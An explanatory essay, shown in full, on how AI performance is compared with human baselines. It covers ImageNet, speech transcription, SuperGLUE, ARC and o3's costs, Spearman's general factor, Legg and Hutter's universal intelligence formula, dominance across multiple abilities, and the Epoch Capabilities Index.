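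In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison with five people, all co-authors. They trained for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge. About a fifth of the images had more than one correct label. In one, a bride and groom stand in front of a fence, and the official answer is "picket fence". Shankar and colleagues therefore changed the scoring to allow one guess per image and accept any label that was true of it.

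By this measure, all five people outscored the "superhuman" programs of early 2015 by 3 to 9 percentage points. The best program of 2020 scored 95.5 percent, higher than two of the five people and lower than the other three. On a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected in the same way, the program's score fell to 89.6 percent. The people's scores barely changed, and even the lowest, 91.1 percent, was higher than the program's.

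The official answers contain far more errors than the organizers estimated in 2014, when they found mistakes in about 0.3 percent of their sample. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the 50,000 images normally used for testing and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. A person who labels such an image correctly may lose a point, while a program that has learned the labelers' habits may gain one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36 percent of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that programs find difficult, though part of that estimate again rests on a single annotator.

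### Careful and ordinary transcribers

Speech researchers define the error rate as the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. For years they quoted a human error rate of 4 percent for telephone conversation. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced this figure to a "personal communication" but found no data to support it.

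Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft measured professional transcribers' error rate without telling them. Microsoft already sent weekly batches of recordings to a transcription firm, where one person typed each recording and another corrected it. One week, Microsoft included the standard test recordings in the batch. Its speech recognition system made slightly fewer errors than the firm on both parts of the test, Switchboard (strangers discussing an assigned topic) and CallHome (calls between friends and relatives).

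Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM doubted the human figures and hired their own transcribers (*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, 2017). They report that they chose three people for the quality of their past work and had a fourth check the results. The first pass took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of audio.

| Transcriber | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
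|---|---:|---:|
| Firm used by Microsoft, ordinary work | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On both parts of the test, IBM's system beat Microsoft's transcribers but lost to IBM's best transcriber. Both human baselines are valid. Microsoft measured what a customer of a transcription firm would normally get, and IBM measured what selected people can do working very carefully. Microsoft's system beat its transcribers on Switchboard by only about 20 words out of 21,400, so the claim of parity was reasonable for ordinary commercial work, but it was false for the best human work.

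The Switchboard part of the test also suited the machines better than the CallHome part. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, 36 also appeared in the recordings used to train the systems. Few of the training recordings were casual calls like those in CallHome. The error rate of IBM's system was nearly twice as high on CallHome as on Switchboard, while the best transcriber's was a third higher.

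IBM measured a human error rate of 5.1 percent in 2017, but *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) still gives 5.8 percent as the lowest rate for human transcribers. It also points out that human transcribers produce the "correct" transcripts of conversation, so some of the errors counted against both people and machines may be disagreements about what the speaker said.

### The SuperGLUE baselines

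SuperGLUE is a set of English tests that includes yes-or-no questions about a passage and judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. The models tested in *SuperGLUE* (2019) scored nearly 20 points below people. Less than two years later, Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 90.3 against a human baseline of 89.8. The AI Index (2021), a yearly report on the field, noted that DeBERTa's score was an average and did not mean machines had surpassed people on every task.

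In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) checked the original papers to see how researchers had obtained the human scores. By then the best systems outscored humans on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks and on two versions of SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia article.

On almost every SuperGLUE task, people and machines answered different sets of questions. Machines answered the whole test, while on six tasks people answered a random sample of 100 questions. For the yes-or-no task, that sample was 3 percent of the test. People got 89 percent of it right, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The best machine's lead was 3.4 points, which is smaller than that margin.

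The answer keys had errors too. In one reading task, the key accepted "mass of the object" as a cause of changes in motion but rejected "the object's mass". In the first version of SQuAD, the researchers treated one worker's answer as the human entry and the other workers' answers as the key. The human score therefore measured how often workers chose exactly the same words, so a worker who chose a slightly longer phrase could lose points for a good answer.

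Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was unreported for one task. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some of the weak human scores. It can't explain all of them, because machines also led on the yes-or-no task, where workers earned the top rate. Other choices favored the humans. For the six tasks with 100 questions, only workers who scored at or above the median during practice could take part, and the official human answer was the majority vote of five of them.

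Declerck and colleagues found no good evidence either that the systems were superhuman at language or that people were still better. Far stronger models have since appeared, so who was ahead on these tests in 2021 is now mostly of historical interest. But newer benchmarks have many of the same faults.

### Missing baselines

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduced tests with questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave a score without the number of people it was based on. Only one stated a time limit for the human participants.

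Standards for reporting such details are recent and cover only part of the field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers must also describe any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why they have no human comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from that spring with the standard and found noticeable gaps, for instance in how they described the testing conditions.

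Academic conferences ask authors for less. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) checked the forms that authors must complete for two major venues, ACL and NeurIPS. Both forms include questions about the instructions and pay that human participants received. But neither form has a question addressing 14 of 22 known problems with evaluations.

### Choices behind a human baseline

The human score on a test depends on whom researchers test and how they combine the results. This is easy to see on ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet, then at Google, published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

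LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, gave the 400 puzzles of the public evaluation set to 946 people recruited online. The human score was 64.2 percent on average, but 98.8 percent if a puzzle counts as solved when at least one of the roughly ten people who tried it succeeded. A quarter of the participants dropped out before finishing, and the average would be 55.9 percent if they had failed all their remaining puzzles and 68.9 percent if they had solved them all. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which used similar puzzles, excluded some people based on their results on very easy ones, which raises the average. Google DeepMind has proposed comparing AI with a broad sample of adults, which would at least settle in advance which humans are meant.

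Pay and instructions affect how hard people try and how well they understand the task. LeGris and colleagues paid $10 for five puzzles, which took 29 minutes on average, and required everyone to solve a practice puzzle first. The ImageNet annotator who had practiced on only 100 images made nearly half of their errors by overlooking the right category in the list. More practice would probably have prevented many of these errors.

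Time and tools can change the result as much as the choice of people. Kang and colleagues asked people the same questions under four conditions, varying how long they saw the image and whether they read the question before or after it. Each participant saw some images for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes, and others for as long as they liked. Human accuracy ranged from 66.9 percent for a glimpse with the question afterward to 81.0 percent for unlimited viewing with the question first. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people in the first of these conditions and six in the second.

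Even with unlimited viewing, people were at a disadvantage when the answer depended on a small detail, because they couldn't zoom in. On one such test, the published human score was 98.95 percent, but Kang and colleagues measured 60.6 percent with unlimited viewing. Much of the gap probably comes from the size of the image on the screen, though the two studies also differed in other ways, including the number of questions.

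Scores for both people and AI depend on how many attempts are allowed. On the ARC puzzles, people solved 47.8 percent on the first try, 60.2 percent within two and 64.2 percent within three, and they learned after each try whether they were right. An AI system can generate hundreds of candidate answers and submit only the one or two that come up most often, so it appears to have made one or two attempts, although each candidate costs money.

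### The price of o3's score

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs a competition based on ARC, test an early version of its o3 model. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5 percent earlier that year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7 percent on 100 unpublished puzzles when it produced six candidate solutions for each, and 87.5 percent when it produced 1,024. ARC Prize put the cost at $26 a puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one. It had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so o3 cost about five times as much as people in the smaller run and 900 times as much in the larger one.

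The 400 public puzzles allow a closer comparison, because LeGris and colleagues had tested people on the same ones.

| Test-taker | Attempts or candidate solutions | Solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Average online worker | 2 attempts | 60.2% | about $2 |
| Average online worker | 3 attempts | 64.2% | about $2 |
| At least one of about ten workers | 3 attempts each | 98.8% | about $21 |
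| o3, smaller run | 6 candidates | 82.8% | about $22 |
| o3, larger run | 1,024 candidates | 91.5% | $1,900 |

The human costs are the $10 payment divided by five puzzles, excluding bonuses and the recruitment site's fees. The o3 costs are estimates, because this version never went on sale. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model generated by the price of a later model, $80 per million tokens. For the smaller run, 111 million tokens at that price come to $8,880, or $22 a puzzle. ARC Prize's table gives $167, apparently because nobody updated that line when the price changed. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original estimate of $6,677 for the whole run, or about $17 a puzzle.

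o3 scored higher than the average online worker but cost much more, whichever of these prices is used. For roughly the price of its smaller run, a customer could have hired ten people, at least one of whom would almost always have found the answer. But the customer would also have needed a way to tell which answer was right, which the study did by checking every attempt.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of ARC's public training puzzles, while the workers had seen one practice puzzle. In its smaller run, o3 was faster than a typical worker, taking 1.3 minutes a puzzle on the unpublished set. In the larger run it took 13.8 minutes, more than twice as long as a typical worker.

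The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, with less computing power for each answer. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41 percent on the unpublished puzzles at its low setting and 53 percent at medium. It scored below 3 percent at both settings on a harder second version of the test. Machines can pass people on accuracy much earlier than on cost. ARC Prize had expected the cost of a given score to fall quickly, so a comparison that includes cost goes out of date sooner than one based on accuracy alone.

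### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. A tired accountant who adds a column wrongly still knows how to add, and a student who has memorized the answers may pass a test without knowing the subject.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. He argues that people and machines may behave differently because they face different limits, even when their underlying abilities are similar. For example, a tiny change to a photograph can make a program mislabel it while people notice nothing, but people's eyes may be too coarse to register the change. Other images look like meaningless patterns to people, yet a program confidently names an object in them. The program has to choose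 from a fixed list of labels, and people given such a list often pick the same label. Firestone recommends giving both sides the same limits before concluding that their abilities differ.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes a related complaint in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that critics examine machines' failures closely but compare the machines with an inflated idea of what people can do. The ARC results support him, since one in six participants who took the evaluation puzzles solved none of those they tried.

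Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, worries more about the opposite mistake, inferring an ability from a high score. A machine may reach the right answer by a shortcut that works only on that test. Declerck and colleagues collected several cases. Some programs could often tell whether a second sentence followed from a first without reading the first, because the workers who wrote the false examples tended to use words such as "not". Another program answered 76 percent of the general questions correctly when they overlapped with its training data, but under 2 percent when neither the question nor the answer had appeared there.

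Mitchell and her co-authors designed ConceptARC to detect such shortcuts. It groups its puzzles by simple ideas, such as one shape being inside another, and includes many variations on each idea. Someone who understands the idea should solve most of the variations, while a shortcut should fail on some.

Test results are enough for a machine's users as long as the work resembles the test. A hospital can judge a program that reads scans by how many diseases it misses, without settling whether it "really" sees them. When the work differs from the test, users have to predict results that nobody has measured, so it matters how the machine got its score. The ImageNet programs of 2020 lost 5 to 8 points on new photographs that people found no harder, and KataGo lost to amateurs who played in a way its training had not covered.

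Whether a company could rely on a speech system's test score depended on the conversations it wanted transcribed. In 2017, it could have relied on IBM's Switchboard score for strangers discussing set topics. On family phone calls, though, the machine would have made about 50% more errors than a careful person.

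## Whether intelligence is one quantity: the argument from 1904 to 2026

A speech system can do well on one kind of telephone call and much worse on another, but people's scores on different mental tests tend to be correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also be better than average at arithmetic and shape puzzles, and psychologists have used this pattern to reduce many scores to one number. If one number also worked for machines, we could use it to rank them alongside people and to give a single date at which machines overtake people in intelligence as a whole.

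### Spearman's general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904, in *General Intelligence*. His clearest results came from a preparatory school that mostly trained boys for Harrow. He had the boys' examination ranks in four subjects, which he adjusted for age, and a ranking of their musical ability. He also tested their hearing by plucking two notes on a stretched wire and asking them to write down which was higher.

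The table shows the correlation between each pair of measures. A correlation of 1 means two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The figures seem to cover only the 22 boys who took music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
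| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive. Musical ability even had a closer relation to classics than to an ear for small differences in pitch.

One explanation is that a single general ability contributes to every subject. Each subject then has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the general ability, and the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.96 for classics and 0.65 for music predict a correlation of 0.96 × 0.65 = 0.62, and Spearman observed 0.63. If the other loadings are 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics and 0.68 for pitch, the products come within about 0.06 of all 15 correlations among the six subjects. A *general factor* is a single number per person that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

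With only 22 boys, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.7. Spearman also corrected his figures for measurement error, and one corrected correlation came out at 1.04, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. He attributed the pattern to some common "Function (or group of Functions)" and wanted far more evidence before accepting it as a general principle.

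*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide agreement that human abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, though measuring more specific abilities improves predictions about people's lives. General intelligence typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test, so at least half of the differences have other sources.

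Psychologists agree less about what causes the correlations. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that they could arise without any general ability. If each test draws on many small, independent abilities, and any two tests share some of them, people who do well on one test will tend to do well on the other. So although the general factor summarizes people's scores well, it may not correspond to any single thing in the brain.

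The American psychologist Howard Gardner made a more radical objection in his 1983 book *Frames of Mind*. He argued that people are equipped for a number of specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose machinery for thinking (recounted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). The correlations count against the strongest version of this view, that a person's abilities are unrelated, but they are compatible with a milder one. A general factor that explains half the differences leaves plenty of room for special talents. Spearman himself noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top of the class.

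Whoever is right about people, the general factor can't simply be applied to machines, because it describes how people differ from one another. People who are good at arithmetic tend to have larger vocabularies, but a pocket calculator has no vocabulary. An IQ score likewise ranks a person against other people, and it predicts other abilities only because those abilities tend to go together in people. Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests, which shows that they can solve the puzzles on those tests. Judging whether they can also do what people with such scores usually can requires separate evidence, such as the correlations that researchers have since looked for among AI models.

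### A formula for any agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence in a way that applied equally to people, animals and machines. Both were AI researchers who later worked at Google DeepMind. They collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

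Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

π is the agent, which can be a program or a person pressing keys. μ is an environment, which is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including those with random events, and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

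The environment's complexity, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the *reference machine*. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million, so a perfect score in the simpler one adds about a thousand times as much to the total. The total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

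There are infinitely many environments, so the formula cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests often rely on this principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. An agent that favors simple explanations will do well in simple environments, which count more toward its score.

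Deep Blue is very unintelligent by this measure because, although it earns a high reward at chess, chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards before. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that no computer could run. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score. They wondered whether some learning programs might score higher than a person, since much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from the senses.

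Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on estimating the scores and acknowledged that turning the formula into a practical test was not straightforward.

More seriously, the ranking depends on the reference machine, which determines the language the programs are written in. A chess program is long in most programming languages but one word long in a language with a built-in command for chess. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, but argued that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. However, the weights are powers of two, so adding even 20 bits to an environment's program divides its weight by about a million.

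Jan Leike and Hutter later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that a suitable reference machine can put almost any agent near the top or the bottom of the scale. For example, an environment might give no reward, ever, to an agent that starts with "left", and the full reward to any other. If this environment has such a short program on the reference machine that it receives 99.9 percent of the total weight, an agent that always starts with "left" scores at most 0.001, however clever it is, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

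In this way Leike and Hutter could give AIXI itself a score close to the lowest possible, and give an agent that does nothing a score close to the highest. The same method can reverse the order of any two agents that ever respond differently to the same events.

Leike and Hutter call such contrived machines unnatural. More ordinary machines might produce similar rankings, though nobody can check this by calculating the scores. But no one has found a rule for identifying the natural machines. Markus Müller tried to find one mathematically in 2010 and failed. Requiring that programs translate easily to and from a standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard.

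Other critics reject the weights regardless of which machine is chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging agents across many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argued that the formula defines a universal intelligence only if one probability distribution over problems is objectively correct. The formula produces a single number for any agent, but only after someone has decided how much each kind of problem matters.

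### The case against one scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for Wired, that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". He pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel, he wrote, can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Calculators and search engines also do some things better than people and others far worse.

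Kelly predicted that AI systems would exceed people on many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He noted that two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, machines as a group could beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine could beat an average person at all of them. He attributed this to the trade-offs engineers always face, which prevent a machine that does everything from matching machines that each do one thing.

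The trade-offs are real, but they do not support the prediction because they apply only to machines of the same generation and cost. A modern phone is faster than ENIAC, holds more data, uses less power and breaks down less often, because the technology improved. Kelly also compared the general machine with specialized machines when he should have compared it with people. A general machine could lose to the best specialized machine at every task and still beat people at every task, just as a phone plays chess worse than a large server but far better than any grandmaster.

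Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, make a more careful case, calling human-level intelligence a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people stop counting an achievement as intelligence once machines manage it, as happened with chess. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. One model of intelligence might score a system at 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give a very different score. The standard may be unprincipled because it favors what humans happen to be good at. People learn languages easily, but they have small working memories, do arithmetic slowly and cannot detect electric fields in water.

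Vagueness is the most serious of these complaints. Researchers can stop a standard from shifting by stating the task and the pass mark in advance. Using people as the standard is reasonable for some purposes, such as finding out which human jobs a machine can do. But researchers would still not know how much a weakness in one ability should count against a strength in another.

Building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman results in some areas with poor results in others and sometimes makes errors that few people would make. KataGo fits this description because it plays Go better than any person until an opponent surrounds a ring of its stones. They conclude that one bizarre mistake does not prove that a system lacks broad ability, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it.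 Nor does a high score on an IQ test prove that a system has broad ability.

They also say, citing Gardner, that intellectual skills correlate poorly even among people. A century of research since Spearman contradicts this. However, their argument about AI does not depend on that claim, because abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines.

### Weights and dominance

A comparison between a person and an AI system can depend heavily on the weight given to each ability. Suppose the two take tests of three abilities, each scored from 0 to 100.

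| | Ability A | Ability B | Ability C | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System | 95 | 90 | 20 | 68 | 49 |

If abilities A, B and C are weighted equally, the system wins by eight points. If C counts for 60 percent of the total, the person wins by eleven. When A and B share the remaining weight equally, the system leads until C's share reaches about 45 percent. Only the weights differ between these cases, and more testing would not settle which weights are right.

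The method of combining the scores also matters. An average lets a very high score make up for a very low one. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root penalizes a low score more. The person still gets 60, but the system gets (95 × 90 × 20)^(1/3), or about 56, so the person scores higher even though each ability counts equally. This method would suit a job in which a failure at any one part ruins the rest.

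If the system improved at C until it scored 95, 90 and 65, it would beat the person with any set of positive weights, and also by the cube-root method. This is *dominance*, where one profile is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on at least one. Only dominance gives a ranking that no choice of weights can reverse. If each side leads on some dimension, anyone can make either side win by putting nearly all the weight on a dimension where it leads.

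Dominance can often show that a system has improved even when it cannot rank the system against a person. If last year's version scored 80, 70 and 15 and the new version scores 95, 90 and 20, the new version dominates the old one and is better whatever the weights. Yet neither version dominates the person or is dominated by the person.

The ranking still depends on which abilities are on the list. Shukla, the boy who adds columns of numbers faster than anyone can key them in, might dominate a calculator user on a list of mental sums, but not if the list also included long multiplication. In the extreme case, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all the environments a computer could simulate, because for every agent there is an environment that rewards exactly its choices and punishes every alternative. So one agent can dominate another only on a limited list, and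 somebody has to justify what is on it.

Many comparisons are clear even without dominance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure. In the example, if everyone who cares about the result gives C between 20 and 40 percent of the weight and splits the rest equally between A and B, they can all agree that the system ranks higher. A useful overall ranking would therefore state the range of weights for which it holds.

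### The impossibility of supersized machines

Three weeks before Kelly's essay appeared, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parodied arguments like his in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, dated April 1. They offered seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a person. In one, they asked what "human-level largeness" could mean. It might be height, volume, weight, or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". They argued that because there are infinitely many measures of size, any future machine will be larger than people on some and smaller on others. In a footnote, they conceded that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

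The joke works because many machines are obviously larger than people. A container ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is larger by any sensible measure. "Larger than a person" is therefore meaningful even though size has no single measure. The same reasoning applies to "smarter than a person", so Kelly is wrong to call that phrase meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Having many dimensions also doesn't rule out a machine that exceeds people on all of them.

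The parody does not show that any two minds can be ranked. Length, width and weight usually increase together, but a giraffe is taller than an elephant and an elephant is heavier than a giraffe, so which is larger depends on the measure. The AI systems that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe are more like the giraffe, which is ahead on some measures and behind on others, than the container ship, which is ahead on all of them. Finding out which one a given system resembles requires measuring it, and the parody offers no evidence about that.

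In another of the seven proofs, Garfinkel and colleagues mock the idea that people who use AI will always stay ahead of it. They observe that a person and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. The argument about AI is even weaker than this parody, because adding a person can't make a machine smaller but can make the results worse, as when a weaker chess player overrules an engine.

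### A machine ahead on every dimension

Some definitions of superhuman AI do not need a scale. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence requires a system to greatly exceed people in "virtually all domains of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote both as stages on a linear scale, but Good's definition describes dominance, in which the machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity. Such a machine would rank above people however those activities were weighted.

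Good's condition is demanding because his reference human is the cleverest person at each activity. No single person is the best physicist, novelist and negotiator, so a machine could be better overall than every living person and still lose to a specialist at each of several tasks. Bostrom's word "virtually" makes the condition easier to meet, but if people keep a lead in a few domains, somebody has to decide whether those domains matter.

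Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such a machine unlikely because they expect people to keep some advantages as long as human brains and AI systems work differently. This difference is a good reason to expect uneven results, but it does not imply that the machine's weakest result will stay below the human one. The improved system in the example has uneven scores of 95, 90 and 65, but it is still ahead of the human score on all three. A machine would probably be far ahead of people at some other abilities by the time it overtook them at its weakest, as Katja Grace of AI Impacts has argued about the first human-level AI.

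The dominance reply therefore shows that superintelligence is a meaningful idea, but gives no reason to think anyone will build it. It also cannot rank the systems that come before superintelligence. At the end of 2026, AI systems exceeded people at many mental tasks while people still led in much physical work, so the argument over how to weight different abilities remained.

### The claim that general intelligence is already here

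In the same month as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's paper, Nature published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, arguing that AI already had general intelligence. They started from a definition of general intelligence as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ...". Erika Johnson's account for the University of California San Diego lists four things they thought general intelligence did not require: perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking, and abilities beyond those of people. No person has the first two, yet people count as generally intelligent.

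Chen and colleagues described three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a 2025 experiment by other researchers at the same university, judges identified the language model GPT-4.5 as human 73 percent of the time, more often than they identified the actual people as human. The middle level includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues argued that the best models had reached the first two levels by February 2026, which is more evidence than anyone requires before crediting a stranger with general intelligence.

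This argument does not need a single scale of intelligence. Chen and colleagues wrote that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but that people clearly have it and a pocket calculator clearly does not, "despite superhuman ability at calculations". Someone can agree that a system is broadly capable without knowing whether it is more or less intelligent than a person. Chen and colleagues are closer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel than their main conclusion suggests, since both groups treat general intelligence as a matter of breadth and neither thinks odd errors rule it out.

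They do not answer Gardner's doubt. In his comment on the article, Easwaran notes that they set aside the view that not even people have general intelligence, because it is too far removed from most discussion of AI. Easwaran himself thinks that people are clearly more general than thermostats and calculators, but that some animals and AI systems differ from people so much that neither side is more general. Dominance would also be expected to rank some pairs clearly and leave others unranked.

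Tim Maudlin, another philosopher who replied on Daily Nous, objected to judging intelligence by behavior at all. In principle, a gigantic table listing a good answer to every possible question could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. This is a good objection to defining intelligence as test performance, but it matters less when comparing results, as long as the work resembles the test.

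In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that general intelligence has always meant coping reliably with new situations, and that high scores on known tests do not show this. They cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The people and models often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently.

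This is a weakness, but it does not by itself refute Chen and colleagues, who never claimed that the models were reliable at everything. Knowing when to be unsure is another dimension of comparison, and an olympiad score does not measure it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also rely on studies of how little work AI could automate. Several of these date from 2023 to 2025 and provide little evidence about the systems of late 2026.

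These replies don't refute the claim that AI has become general, if "general" means competent at a wide range of mental tasks. The stronger claim, that AI has reached the human level, still depends on which tasks count. Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues began with the tasks people can do, then dismissed the demand that an intelligent system have a body as bias in favor of humans. Their reason was that the physicist Stephen Hawking lost nearly all movement without becoming less intelligent. But leaving out bodily skills gives them a weight of zero. If ability C in the example were manual skill, leaving it out would raise the system's average from 68 to 92.5, while the person's would stay at 60.

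## Single-number measures of AI capability and their limits, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who compare AI models have looked for ways to avoid choosing the weight of each test themselves. Some estimate the weights from the scores. Others convert every result into hours of human work, a unit that people already understand.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because models that all score 0 percent, or all score 100 percent, may still differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, therefore combined about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and used it to rate about 200 models.

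The index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of tests together from the scores. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50 percent. The slope, a, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

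On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88 percent is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) = 0.88. A model that scores 27 percent is 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) = 0.27, so the two models are 3 units apart. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, models with the same scores would be only 1.5 units apart.

The method can also compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose the better of these two models scores 27 percent on a harder benchmark, also with a slope of 1, and a third model scores 88 percent on the same benchmark. The third model is 3 units above the better model and so 6 units above the weaker one. With real scores, these comparisons never agree exactly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive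 a rating.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixed the published scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. GPT-5 had a rating of 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale, so a rating of 150 doesn't mean a model is 15 percent more capable than one rated 130.

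### How much one number captures

Like the schoolboys Spearman studied, AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks (15 according to its method section) and correlated the rankings for each pair. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

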